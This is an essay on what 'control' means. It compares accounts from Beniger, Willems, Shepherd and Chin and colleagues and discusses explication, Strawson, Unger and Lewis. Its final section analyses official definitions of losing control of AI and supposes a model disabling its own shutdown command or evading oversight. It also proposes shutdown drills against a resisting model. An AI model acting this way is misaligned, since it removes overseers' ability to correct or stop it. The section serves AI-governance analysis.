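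People are also poor judges of ΔP. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students how much control they had over a green light by pressing or not pressing a button. In one version, the light came on in 75 per cent of trials whatever the students did, so ΔP was zero. Students who were not depressed still tended to think they had a fair amount of control. An official who often gets the result he wants could make the same mistake, which is a reason not to rely on a controller's own account of how much control he has.

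Beniger set stricter requirements for how control works than for how strong it must be. In the passages that Whiki copies, he held that control always involves comparing the present state with a goal, and that this requires information and communication in both directions. A poster that nobody follows up would hardly count as control, but a campaign that surveys smokers and uses the results to redesign its posters easily would, even if it persuaded very few of them.

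### Control without sensing

The engineer Maxim Raginsky, in *Image of Control (II)*, objects that this leaves out many controllers. He draws on Jan Willems, a mathematician who worked on control theory and pointed to devices such as pressure valves, heat sinks and shock absorbers, which neither process signals nor calculate a response. They work by restricting what the system they are connected to can do.

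A car's shock absorber shows how. Suppose that one wheel carries 400 kilograms on a spring. If the body of the car is x metres from its resting height and moves at speed v, its acceleration a is given by

400·a = −16,000·x − c·v,

where c is the strength of the shock absorber. Without one, c is zero, and a car that hits a bump and rises 10 centimetres keeps bouncing 10 centimetres up and down, about once a second. With c = 1,600, the next bounce reaches only about 1.2 centimetres. The absorber is a piston in a tube of oil, and it slows the movement because oil resists being pushed through small holes.

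A sensor, a computer and a motor could apply exactly the same force as the piston. The car would then move in the same way, so nobody could tell from the ride alone whether anything was measuring its speed. If the motor controls the bouncing, the piston seems to control it too.

Raginsky's example from biology is the network of blood vessels. Without it, blood would slosh around the body and oxygen would reach the cells far too slowly. The vessels channel the flow without measuring anything. Beniger could reply that a genetic program built the vessels, but Raginsky answers that how a device came to exist is separate from how it works now.

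Raginsky says that Beniger equated all control with feedback from measurements. That is slightly too strong, because Beniger also counted the Jacquard loom of 1801 as control, and it wove patterns from punched cards without checking the cloth. Unlike the shock absorber, though, the loom follows a program.

Passive control has the opposite weakness to ΔP, as it includes things nobody would normally call controllers. A mountain restricts where a river can flow. When a plumber joins two pipes, the pressure at the joint has to be equal in both, so each pipe restricts the other. We ordinarily say that an embankment controls a river and a mountain doesn't, because somebody built the embankment to keep the water out of the fields. Since the purpose is the builder's, it may be more accurate to say that she controls the river with the embankment.

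Principia Cybernetica Web excludes the two pipes by defining control as one-sided. The controller can change the controlled system in any way, including by destroying it, while the system affects the controller only by changing what the controller perceives. Two people who control each other count as two separate cases. Taken literally, the definition also excludes the driver, because a car can injure its driver as well as change what he perceives. Principia Cybernetica Web says that its definition is meant to be as universal as possible, and that it covers some systems most writers would not call control.

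### Keeping a quantity near a chosen value

A stricter account makes the thermostat the model for all control. On this account, control requires a quantity that the controller senses, a reference value for that quantity, and actions that reduce the difference between the two. William Powers's perceptual control theory applies this to people. It describes a person as many such controllers, where the higher ones set reference values for the lower ones. When someone drives to work, the goal of getting there sets the route, the route sets the car's intended position on the road, and that position sets the angle of the steering wheel.

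Powers used two rubber bands knotted together to demonstrate how to find out what somebody is controlling. He held one end, gave the other to a volunteer, and asked her to keep the knot above a dot on the table. If the bands are equal, the knot sits halfway between the two hands. When Powers moved his hand 10 centimetres to the left, the knot would have moved 5 centimetres if the volunteer had kept her hand still. It hardly moved, because she moved her hand 10 centimetres to the right.

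To test for control, one gently disturbs a quantity and compares how far it moves with how far it would move if nobody responded. If it moves much less, one looks for the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that this action stops when the controller can no longer sense the quantity. The test shows what the volunteer is controlling without relying on her account of it. It also distinguishes control from force. An avalanche may flatten a village, but it would not change course if the village were half a mile to the east.

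The test works well for a car's position in its lane and fairly well for the noise in a classroom. It is harder to apply to a government, because "control of the valley" doesn't name a quantity. Observers would have to choose something to measure, such as the share of disputes that people take to the government's courts, and they might choose differently.

The thermostat account leaves out some clear cases of control in the ordinary sense. A marksman controls where his bullet will land until he fires, and a weaver controls the pattern by choosing the cards, though neither can correct the result afterwards. The account also counts some failures as control. A thermostat connected to a boiler that is much too small has a sensor, a reference value and a response in the right direction, but the house stays cold.

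### Being able to do it again

In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) makes success the main requirement for control. He imagines Frankie, a very bad baseball player, who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his swing caused it, so his ΔP for that pitch was high. But if the ball had come an inch higher or a mile an hour slower, he would have missed.

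To measure Frankie's control, Shepherd would keep the intention the same, vary the circumstances, and count how often Frankie succeeds. An agent's degree of control over a result is its success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. Most of these circumstances never occur, so the count partly depends on what would have happened in them.

The success rate also depends on how exact the result has to be. In Shepherd's example, a darts player aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, and the dart lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Whether he controls the dart therefore depends on how close it has to land, just as whether a house's temperature is under control depends on the range allowed.

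Control also depends on the circumstances, and Shepherd distinguishes two ways of varying them. One is to add a motive that interferes, such as fear or temptation. He describes a basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws but has just missed three in a row, and who now needs one to save the game. At his usual rate, he would miss all of a given three throws only about once in 1,400 times. Pressure may be lowering his success rate, in which case he has less control in tense games than the 91 per cent suggests.

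The other way is to change the surroundings. With his own darts in his own pub, an amateur may hit the target as often as a professional, but throw badly everywhere else. The professional throws well almost anywhere, and so has control across a wider range of circumstances.

Shepherd's account also explains why getting the intended result may not show control. He borrows a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise makes a herd of pigs stampede and trample the enemy to death. The man intended the death and his shot caused it, but shots don't normally kill that way. Shepherd requires the result to come about in one of the ways that usually produce the agent's successes.

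He treats luck on a smaller scale similarly. If a player makes half his free throws, and nothing relevant distinguishes a hit from a miss, he exercises just as much control when he misses as when he scores. A teacher whose class is silent one morning because the three noisiest pupils have flu gets what she wanted, but she has no more control than she had the day before.

The hard part is choosing the circumstances. Shepherd calls a set well selected if it gives "an interesting measure" of the agent's control, and people are interested in different things. If one head teacher inspects only morning lessons and another inspects only the last lesson on Friday, they will get different success rates for the same teacher. Both figures can be correct, as long as each head says which lessons she counted. Naming the disturbances in a control claim gives the same information.

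Choosing which conditions to include is even harder for an evolving system. The pubs a darts player will play in will resemble those he has already played in, but a doctor can't include a kind of resistance to treatment that nobody has imagined.

Shepherd admits that people rarely speak this precisely. He thinks everyday talk of control refers loosely to success rates, and is sometimes helpful and sometimes confused. His account fits the driver and the teacher well, but it starts from an agent's intentions or goals, so a thermostat has control only if we treat its setting as a goal.

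### Setting goals and getting them

For Chin and colleagues, being in control includes choosing goals as well as achieving them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. The goals must be plausible, success must be reliable, and the result must not be "a foregone conclusion".

Each condition excludes something. Travelling faster than light is not a plausible goal. Winning the lottery without cheating is possible, but nobody can do it reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what she wants, but only because the sun was going to rise anyway. The last condition rules out control by doing nothing, and a ΔP of zero would show the same lack of control.

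Chin and colleagues leave control *over* something out of the definition because the phrase suggests that one thing dominates another and hides the choice of goals. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good his harvest is. His control over his fields doesn't give him control of what he wanted them for.

They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal. The entity can be a person, a company or something as vague as the field of mathematics. It can also be part of its own system, as a teacher is when her lessons depend on her personality. They set out four requirements for an entity to be in control, which a delivery company can illustrate.

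1. The company must be able to set goals and change them. If snow closes a road, it may have to send the parcels by rail, deliver them late or cancel the delivery.
2. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again. Its interventions can be indirect. It doesn't hold the steering wheel, but it can offer drivers a bonus for arriving on time.
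3. It needs enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets, which is Ashby's requisite variety. What counts is the capacity that it will actually use. A spare lorry doesn't help if company policy forbids anyone to drive it.
4. The goals of its parts must fit together where they meet. It doesn't matter to the company that a driver wants to learn the guitar, unless he practises during deliveries.

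The third and fourth requirements can conflict. If the company lets drivers choose their own routes, they can avoid more traffic jams but also have more opportunities to do things the company doesn't want. If it dictates every turn, they may be stuck when a road closes. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci uses the term "control paradox" for a similar problem, in which someone may have to give up control of the details to keep control of the larger goal.

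This explains how a teacher can control a class without controlling each pupil's movements. She sets goals for the lesson and leaves the pupils to decide how to hold their pens. It also explains why Chin and colleagues don't expect anyone to have absolute control, because no goal is certain, no loop works perfectly, no capacity covers every disturbance, and any part with its own goals has some power to pursue them.

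### Control of a machine and control of what people want

Under the definition by Chin and colleagues, people can lose control without a machine gaining any. If a court receives so much fake evidence made with AI that it can't decide cases fairly, it has lost control of something it cares about, though no AI has taken over the court. Writers on AI often use "loss of control" differently, to mean that people can no longer constrain what a machine does.

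In debates about autonomous weapons and AI, people often ask for "meaningful human control", which means having certain abilities over a machine. These can include being able to understand what it is doing, change its goals, limit its actions, overrule its decisions and switch it off.

It is possible to have one kind of control without the other. Suppose a program runs a town's water supply so well that the residents always have clean water, but nobody in the town understands the program or can stop it. The residents reliably get what they want but have no control over the program. In another town, an engineer can switch the program off whenever he likes, but none of the pumps work without it. He has control over the program, but switching it off would leave the town without water.

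The apparent advantage of the first town's residents depends on the program continuing to behave as it does. If it starts to save money by cleaning the water less thoroughly, they cannot correct it. Chin and colleagues could say that these residents were never fully in control, because they couldn't change the goal or intervene. That seems right, but then control again requires some power over the machine, or a replacement for it. How much the residents need depends on how likely the program is to change, so they would need more with an evolving program.

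### How plausible and how reliable

A standard of reliability that suits a power station wouldn't suit an artist, so Chin and colleagues reasonably leave the standard to whoever sets the goal. But this makes some disputes impossible to settle. Under the Bank of England, inflation was between 1 and 3 per cent in 13 years out of 21. The Bank was in control of inflation if "reliably" means more often than not, but not if it means nineteen years in twenty. Leaving the standard open also lets an institution that sets its own goals pass almost any test, because it decides what counts as reliable too.

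Chin and colleagues stretch this sense of control in one of their own examples. They argue that Google DeepMind can be said to be in control of its long-term goal, artificial general intelligence, because it is making meaningful progress towards it, though they accept that people dispute what the term means and that success is uncertain. But making progress towards a goal is different from reliably achieving it. A climber can make progress on five attempts and still turn back near the summit each time.

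The word "plausible" causes a different problem. Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. By this definition, a prisoner whose only goal is to do fifty press-ups a day is in control, but a surgeon who succeeds at almost everything and also hopes to cure an incurable disease is not. Chin and colleagues can reply that control exists at different levels, and that the prisoner has lost the ability to set most goals. But that reply requires counting the goals a person could have achieved if she had chosen them, as well as those she did choose, because otherwise people could gain control just by wanting less.

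The accounts can't be put in a single order from loose to strict, because each is strict about something different.

| Account | What it requires | Clear case it leaves out | Doubtful case it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beniger | influence with a purpose, guided by information | a shock absorber | a campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred |
| Willems | a restriction on what another system can do | few, if any | a mountain beside a river |
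| Thermostat account | sensing, a reference value and correction | a marksman's aimed shot | a boiler too small to warm the house |
| Shepherd | repeated success in carrying out an intention or goal | a thermostat, taken by itself | a darts player tested only in his own pub |
| Chin and colleagues | setting plausible goals and reliably achieving them | a thermostat, taken by itself | a prisoner who asks for very little |

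For a system that evolves, Shepherd's account is probably the most useful starting point, because people can measure a success rate and argue about it. It needs two additions from the other accounts. The success rate should be higher than it would have been if nobody had acted, and the controller should have been able to get a different result if she had wanted to. With these additions, the account distinguishes an oncologist who holds a tumour back from one whose patient's tumour was growing slowly anyway.

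### The case for dropping the word

Some writers would rather not use the word "control" for living or social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who describe control of such systems as a fantasy that is now collapsing. In their view, a society or an organisation continually produces and maintains itself, so outsiders can disturb it, but its own workings determine how it responds. They compare political systems to turbulent ecologies, in which sudden shifts can happen at any time. Instead of control, they recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

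The systems analyst Donella Meadows reached a similar view in her essay *Dancing with Systems*. She thought that complex systems with many feedback loops are too unpredictable to control, but that people can design and redesign them and learn to work with them, which she compared to dancing. Her advice included watching how a system behaves before interfering with it and staying ready to learn from mistakes.

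There is also a moral reason to avoid the word "control". Calling someone's husband controlling is a criticism. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues cite, notes that self-control is usually good, while control over other people can amount to slavery. A teacher may prefer to say she leads her class, and a doctor may prefer to say she manages an illness.

Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is partly one of framing. Observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it in a useful direction is very close to what they call indirect control, of which the delivery company's bonus is an example. Watson and Brezovec emphasise how little an outsider can do, while Chin and colleagues emphasise what remains possible. Chin and colleagues add that without the word "control", it becomes harder to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who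 can't.

Meadows's advice supports this reply. She recommended policies that adjust themselves, and praised President Jimmy Carter's proposal to tax petrol in proportion to the share of its oil that the United States imported. For example, if imports would be 50 per cent of the total without a tax, and each cent of tax lowers them by half a percentage point, then a tax of one cent per percentage point of imports makes them settle at about 33 per cent. If something pushes the untaxed share up to 60 per cent, the tax rises automatically and imports settle at 40 per cent, an increase of about 7 points instead of 10. Like a thermostat, the tax responds to changes in imports, so nobody has to predict the demand for oil.

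If the claim that an outsider can't instruct a system only means that the system responds according to its own workings, it would also imply that drivers don't control their cars. A car turns when the driver moves the wheel because of how its steering works, and it wouldn't turn if the steering column were broken. If 29 pupils out of 30 open their books when the teacher asks, each of them decided to do so, but she can still rely on the response. An unreliable response would count against her control, for example if the pupils had learned to ignore her.

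Part of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose one mayor tries to reduce traffic in the town centre with bans and fines, and another tries to do it by talking to residents and moving the bus stops. Whatever the mayors call their methods, someone can count the cars, compare the numbers with those in similar towns, and see how often each method works and whether either does better than doing nothing.

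The remaining difference is whose aims have to give way. Attunement may lead the second mayor to conclude that the town depends on its traffic and that she should stop trying to reduce it. Chin and colleagues would also let her change her goal as part of being in control. But she would have to say that she had changed it, and she would still count as having failed to achieve her original goal of fewer cars.

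## Whether a looser definition changes the subject

People who loosen the definition of control can be asked to admit that they have changed the subject, just as a mayor who gives up on reducing traffic has to admit that she has changed her goal. If they say that a doctor or a chemist controls an evolving system, a critic can object that Goldenfeld asked about control and they have answered an easier question.

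### Replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought researchers should often replace a vague concept with a more exact one. He called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives his example of the everyday concept of a fish, which used to include whales. Biologists found it more useful to exclude them, even though whales had been a clear case of the old concept.

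Carnap judged a new concept by four tests, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases. It should be more exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems. And it should be as simple as the other tests allow.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains the tests with Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, and a thermometer measures it exactly. Temperature also appears in a simple law that relates a gas's pressure to its volume.

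The table applies the tests to three definitions of control.

| Test | Strict control | Regulation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | low, because it excludes heated houses and good drivers | high for most cases | low, because it includes posters and film recommendations |
| Exactness | high | high once someone has filled in a control claim | high once someone has decided what would have happened otherwise |
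| Fruitfulness | many theorems, but few that help with evolving systems | limits on variety, information and disturbances | measurable effects, but few general laws |
| Simplicity | high | low, because a control claim has six parts | high, because one number can express it |

Regulation is closest to the ordinary meaning of "control", but unlike a control claim, it doesn't cover directed evolution, which aims to reach a goal rather than stay there.

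Which test matters most depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding where to put the motors on a crane needs theorems, so strict control suits her. A health department checking whether its posters work has to measure influence, and a hospital that has to keep infections rare needs regulation. Carnap's method allows several definitions of one concept, and none of them is the correct one. But this also lets people pick whichever definition gives the answer they want.

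### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication can't solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that to offer a scientific concept in such a case is "to change the subject".

Pinder argues that Strawson's point was subtler than this phrase suggests. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and neither of them seems mistaken, so it looks as though the plate is neither warm nor cold. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because they can check with a thermometer. But they still don't know what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed convincing. Strawson thought a solution has to explain both.

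Control raises a similar puzzle. It seems that nobody can control a tumour that evolves resistance to its treatment, but also that the doctors in the prostate trial had a few tumours under control for more than four years. Stating each control claim in full removes the conflict, as it did for the two neighbours who disagreed about a heated house. But Strawson would still want to know why both original statements seemed right.

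Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. He argued that nobody criticises a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, which cuts very thin slices, for avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, pointed out that the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, while Strawson was talking about people who do have a problem about ordinary language.

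It matters what the person asking wants to know. Goldenfeld presumably wanted to learn about bacteria and tumours, and more exact concepts can help with that. A patient who asks whether the infections on her ward are under control wants to know whether she is likely to catch one. If the doctor replies that the ward isn't controllable in Kalman's sense, he hasn't answered her question.

Philosophers have returned to Strawson's objection because many now work on conceptual engineering, which means assessing concepts and trying to improve them. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, argues that defenders and critics of new definitions both rely on an unclear idea of what a subject is. Suppose two people say "the leaves are green", but one means olive green and the other laurel green. They are loosely talking about the same thing, the leaves' being green, but strictly about different shades.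 Defenders of a new definition point to the loose subject, which has stayed the same, and critics point to the strict one, which has changed, so neither side can refute the other. Belleri concludes that we can dismiss the objection in its current forms, although the practical problems behind it, such as misunderstandings, are real.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, think that how much continuity of topic people need, and of what kind, depends on what matters in a particular conversation. They agree that some changes in meaning are too large, since anyone who used "justice" to mean shoes would no longer be talking about justice.

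One can test whether a looser definition of control changes the subject by checking whether the conclusions people draw from the word still hold. Suppose a hospital used to say that infections were under control when no patient caught one, and now says so when fewer than one patient in a hundred does. A healthy visitor who hears "under control" can still reasonably conclude that it is safe to visit, so for her the subject hasn't changed in any way that matters. It would have changed if the hospital meant only that infections were somewhat rarer than they would have been without its efforts. But even the one-in-a-hundred definition could badly mislead a patient with a weak immune system, for whom that rate may be too high.

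Sometimes a new subject is better than the old one. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) argues that conceptual engineers should aim to change topics for the better and accept the risk that people will talk past each other. The hospital can reduce this risk by announcing the new definition with the new figures.

### Whether "control" is like "flat"

A more radical critic could say that "control" has always had a strict meaning, and that people who say a driver controls her car are speaking loosely. The philosopher Peter Unger made this kind of argument about the word "flat" in the 1970s. He held that nothing can be flatter than something flat. If a desk is flatter than a pavement, then the pavement isn't flat, and if a sheet of glass is flatter than the desk, then the desk isn't flat either. He concluded that hardly anything is flat. Unger called such words absolute terms and thought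 that "certain" was another. He also held that people can only know what they are certain of, and concluded that they know hardly anything.

If "control" is an absolute term, an ordinary driver doesn't control her car, because a racing driver would control it better. People could still say that she controls it, which would be false but useful. Stoutenburg defends the idea that people regularly say false things to good effect in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*. For example, a friend who says "I'll be there in a minute" and takes five has said something false, but she may still have communicated well.

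Unger proposed a test for absolute terms. "This road is very flat" means roughly that it is very nearly flat, but "this road is very bumpy" doesn't mean that it is very nearly bumpy. "Control" gives mixed results on this test. A firefighter who says that one fire is more under control than another may well mean that it is closer to being under control. But when a head teacher says that one teacher has more control over her class than another, both teachers may have control, just as two roads can both be bumpy. Unger also held that adding "absolutely" to an absolute term doesn't change the meaning of a sentence, but "she has absolute control of the car" clearly claims more than "she has control of the car".

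Control also has no obvious upper limit, unlike flatness, which is greatest when a surface has no bumps. The operator of a cart that passes Kalman's rank test could still have more control, for example by being able to move it faster or in stronger winds. If only the greatest possible control counted as control, even strict control wouldn't qualify.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), accepted that "flat" is an absolute term but rejected Unger's conclusion. He argued that every conversation has standards of precision, which speakers can change by what they say. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes, but not for a surveyor's. When Unger says that the desk is flatter than the pavement, he raises the standard by drawing attention to small bumps in the pavement. The pavement isn't flat by the new standard, but it was flat by the old one,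 under which those bumps were too small to affect either whether the pavement was flat or whether the desk was flatter.

Lewis gave a similar account of "can", a word that most definitions of control rely on. A politician in trouble says that he must either destroy the evidence or make up an excuse, and asks what else he can do. Someone replies that he can put the public interest first. He had been ignoring that possibility, but once she mentions it, it counts as something he can do.

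On this view, context determines which exceptions count against a claim of control. Someone who says a doctor has a tumour under control is usually ignoring what might happen in twenty years, while someone who says nobody can control a tumour is counting every possible mutation over any length of time. This gives the explanation Strawson wanted. Both statements seem right because each is true by the standard it brings to mind, and people don't notice the standard changing because the word "control" stays the same.

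Lewis also noticed that people raise standards more easily than they lower them. In an argument about whether a hospital has infections under control, for example, anyone who mentions one more thing that could go wrong will usually seem to have won. Lewis saw no reason to think that the higher standard is more correct, and wrote that "it is no fault in a context that we can move out of it."

Stoutenburg's own examples raise a difficulty for this view. Suppose a woman says she is sure her car is parked behind her flat, and a friend points out that someone may have towed it within the last hour. She will probably stop being sure, but she will also think she shouldn't have been sure before, rather than that her statement was fine by the old standard. A hospital manager might react the same way if she said infections were under control and a reporter then asked about a strain her laboratory can't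 detect.

Lewis's account explains which exceptions speakers ignore, but not which ones they are entitled to ignore. If the undetectable strain is already common in neighbouring hospitals, the manager should have considered it even if nobody in the room had thought of it. A control claim should therefore cover any disturbance likely to harm the people who rely on the claim, not only those the speakers had in mind.

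### Raising the standard and stretching the word

In a 1949 paper on Bertrand Russell, the philosopher Paul Edwards described a man who says there are no physicians in New York. By "physician", the man means someone with a medical degree who can cure any illness in less than two minutes. Edwards called this a high redefinition. The claim is true in the man's sense, but it doesn't contradict what anyone else believes about New York, and it gives no one a reason not to see a doctor there.

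Chin and colleagues mention an argument about AI, from a 2021 work by Lee, that people can't lose control because they never had it. This may be the same mistake. People never had strict control, but drivers don't have strict control of their cars either, and they still lose control of them on ice.

There is nothing wrong with raising a standard openly. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, the old concept of a planet didn't settle whether they had found a tenth one. They adopted a more exact definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. The number of planets fell, and everyone understood that this was because the definition had changed. Haider is similarly open about defining "complete" control strictly, and also recommends practical safeguards. But the title, *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, leaves out the word "complete", so someone who reads only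 the title could conclude that any attempt at containment is hopeless.

People make the opposite mistake when they lower the standard and keep the word. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) saw both tendencies among his fellow political scientists. He complained that most of them were "unconscious thinkers", while a sophisticated minority were overconscious and took their standards from the physical sciences.

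Sartori worried mainly about what happens to concepts when researchers apply them to more countries. He recommended removing some of a concept's defining features so that it fits more cases, which Mair (2008) describes as making it lighter so that it can travel farther. If researchers instead apply the original concept to cases that don't fit, they stretch it. However, people can infer less from the fact that a concept applies when it has fewer defining features.

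Suppose that 95 of a country's 100 hospitals have some influence over how common resistant infections are, but only 40 of them keep these infections below one in a hundred. Someone who learns that a hospital is one of the 40 can rule out its being one of the 60 that miss this limit. Learning only that it has some influence rules out just the five hospitals that have none. The broader category is harmless as long as people call it influence. A minister stretches the concept of control if he announces that 95 hospitals have resistance "under control" and lets the public assume that they all meet the limit.

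We can follow Sartori's rule too strictly. Teachers, drivers and governments have control in overlapping ways, and if we removed from the definition every feature that any of them lacks, very little would be left. Adding a word or two is often better, as in "control of the average temperature" or "control for about a year", so that people know what is missing.

### Two arguments that switch definitions

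An argument equivocates if it relies on one meaning of a word in one step and on another meaning in a later step. One such argument starts from a proof that strict control is impossible and ends in despair:

1. To control a system is to be able to bring it to any chosen state with certainty.
2. Nobody can do this with an evolving system.
3. So nobody can control an evolving system.
4. If nobody can control a system, nobody can do anything useful about it.
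5. So nobody can do anything useful about an evolving system.

No single meaning of "control" makes both step 3 and step 4 true. The conclusion in step 3 follows if "control" has its strict sense, but step 4 is then false, because turning on the boiler is useful even though nobody has strict control of a heated house. If "control" means being able to make good outcomes more likely, step 4 becomes plausible but step 3 is false, since chemists who breed enzymes do this.

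Another argument starts from evidence of influence and ends in reassurance:

1. To control a system is to be able to make its outcomes more or less likely.
2. The operators of this system can make harmful outcomes less likely.
3. So the operators control the system.
4. If its operators control a system, it is safe.
5. So this system is safe.

Suppose the system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year without the operators and a 6 per cent chance with them. The operators control it in the sense of step 1. But over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent, so the system isn't safe. Step 4 would be much more plausible if "control" meant keeping accidents very unlikely for as long as the system runs, but the operators haven't shown they can do that.

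These arguments are hard to spot when different people make different steps of the argument. For example, a mathematician might prove a theorem about strict control, and a journalist might add that nothing can be done. Or a company's press office might say that everything is under control after an engineer reports that a safeguard has reduced accidents.

Carnap found a similar confusion in the word "confirm". The philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed that some plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other. For example, seeing rain in Paris makes the statement "it is raining in Paris and the moon is made of cheese" more probable, so it seems to confirm that statement. Whatever confirms the whole statement should also confirm each part, so rain in Paris seems to confirm that the moon is made of cheese.

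The reasoning fails because the rain only raises the probability of the pair from almost zero to slightly more. Evidence that made the pair highly probable would also make each statement in it highly probable. Carnap removed the absurd result by defining raising a probability separately from making it high. The reassuring argument about the operators rests on the same confusion, since the risk of accidents can fall without becoming low.

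### How much control blame requires

A definition of control also affects whom people blame. Most people wouldn't blame a driver for hitting a fence if another car had pushed him off the road, because he couldn't control what happened. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that consistently blaming people only for what they can control would erode most of the blame people ordinarily think is deserved.

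One of Nagel's examples is a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. People would blame an equally careless driver much less if no child ran out, although neither driver controlled that. Even if we blamed both only for their carelessness, we would still be blaming them for something partly outside their control, because it depends partly on their temperaments, which they didn't choose, and on whether life put them in a situation where it mattered. Nagel argued that if we subtract everything outside their control, almost nothing remains to blame them for.

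Nagel's argument looks like a high redefinition of control, because it requires people to control all the causes of what they do. Nagel denied raising the standard and thought he was applying the ordinary one to a fuller account of the facts. If a driver's lack of control over another car excuses him, his lack of control over his own temperament arguably should too.

One reply is that the other car excuses the driver because it takes away his ability to steer, not simply because he didn't choose it. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without controlling the weather, and a lorry driver can likewise have his brakes checked without having chosen his temperament. This is a good reason to keep blaming both drivers for their carelessness. But it doesn't explain why people blame one more than the other, since both had the same control over their brakes.

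A condition that is too loose makes people answerable for too much. If any influence counts as control, and people are answerable for whatever they control, then someone who recommends a film is answerable when her friend stays up late to watch it and fails an exam. A more serious case is an employee who supervises an automated machine. Her employer may say she is in control, although she has two seconds to notice a fault and no reliable way to correct it. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely affect, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

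Holding people answerable only when they have a large influence doesn't work either. Suppose ten inspectors are each assigned to check an aircraft wing separately, and each has an even chance of finding a crack. If nine of them check, they all miss it once in 512 times, so the tenth check lowers the chance of missing it by only about 0.1 percentage points. If all ten skip the inspection, each can say that she expected her own check to make almost no difference. Under this rule, none of them would be to blame, even though the wing was never inspected.

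It is often better to ask what a person could have done than how much doing it would have changed the outcome. Each inspector could have looked at the wing, so each is responsible for not looking. A nurse is responsible for washing her hands but not for every infection on the ward. The employee at the machine could do nothing comparable, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.

### Official definitions of losing control of AI

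Governments and their advisers now have to decide what would count as losing control of an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a section on assessing this risk. Two assessors who define loss of control differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that existing definitions vary widely. Some include failures that already happen in current AI, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems.

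The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds in its summary that regaining control could be expensive or impossible. The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

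The table compares them using the parts of a control claim.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses control | everyone | "humans", without saying which |
| What they can no longer do | not defined | direct, modify or shut down the model |
| How reliably they could do it before | not defined | "reliably", without a figure |
| Against what disturbances | not defined | not defined, though it lists possible causes such as deception |
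| For how long | until someone regains control, which may be impossible | not defined |

The Safety Report's description is circular because it explains loss of control using the word "control". It mentions abilities a system might need to escape control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, but these are possible causes of the loss and don't define it. Chin and colleagues make the same criticism of the literature in general, saying it often discusses losing control without first establishing what control is.

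The Code is more specific, but its meaning depends heavily on "reliably". Inside Privacy notes that, according to the Safety Report, no combination of current methods completely eliminates failures in AI systems. So if "reliably" meant "without ever failing", every current model would already be out of control, as in Edwards's example of the physicians. "More often than not" would be too loose, because a company could then fail to shut down its model four times in ten and still be in control.

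The two definitions can also give different results for the same case. Suppose a company publishes a model that anyone can download. The company can't modify or shut down the copies, but each user can shut down her own. If "humans" in the Code means the developer, the company lost control when it published the model. Under the Safety Report's description, nobody has lost control, because someone still controls each copy, even if some of those users are criminals.

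Suppose a model disables its own shutdown command, and engineers need an hour to cut its power. They arguably lost control for that hour under the Code, but may not have under the Safety Report's description, because they regained it quickly and with little effort.

The gaps matter more in the Code than in the Safety Report. Independent experts wrote the Safety Report, and it makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they comply with European law. They have to decide which risks and incidents the Code covers, and two companies could interpret "reliably" differently without either breaking a rule.

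Apollo Research proposes three grades of loss of control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Chin and colleagues explain that the grade depends on how severe the loss is and how long it lasts. The scheme would separate the hour without a shutdown command from a permanent loss, but they object that it still doesn't define control itself.

An official could fill the gap by specifying a test. For example, a company might have to show that it can stop every copy of a model it runs within five minutes, in at least 999 of 1,000 unannounced drills, including drills in which the model resists. These figures are illustrative, and a drill can't include a method of resistance that nobody has thought of. But an inspector could check whether the company met the standard, and the company would have to disclose any later change to the figures.
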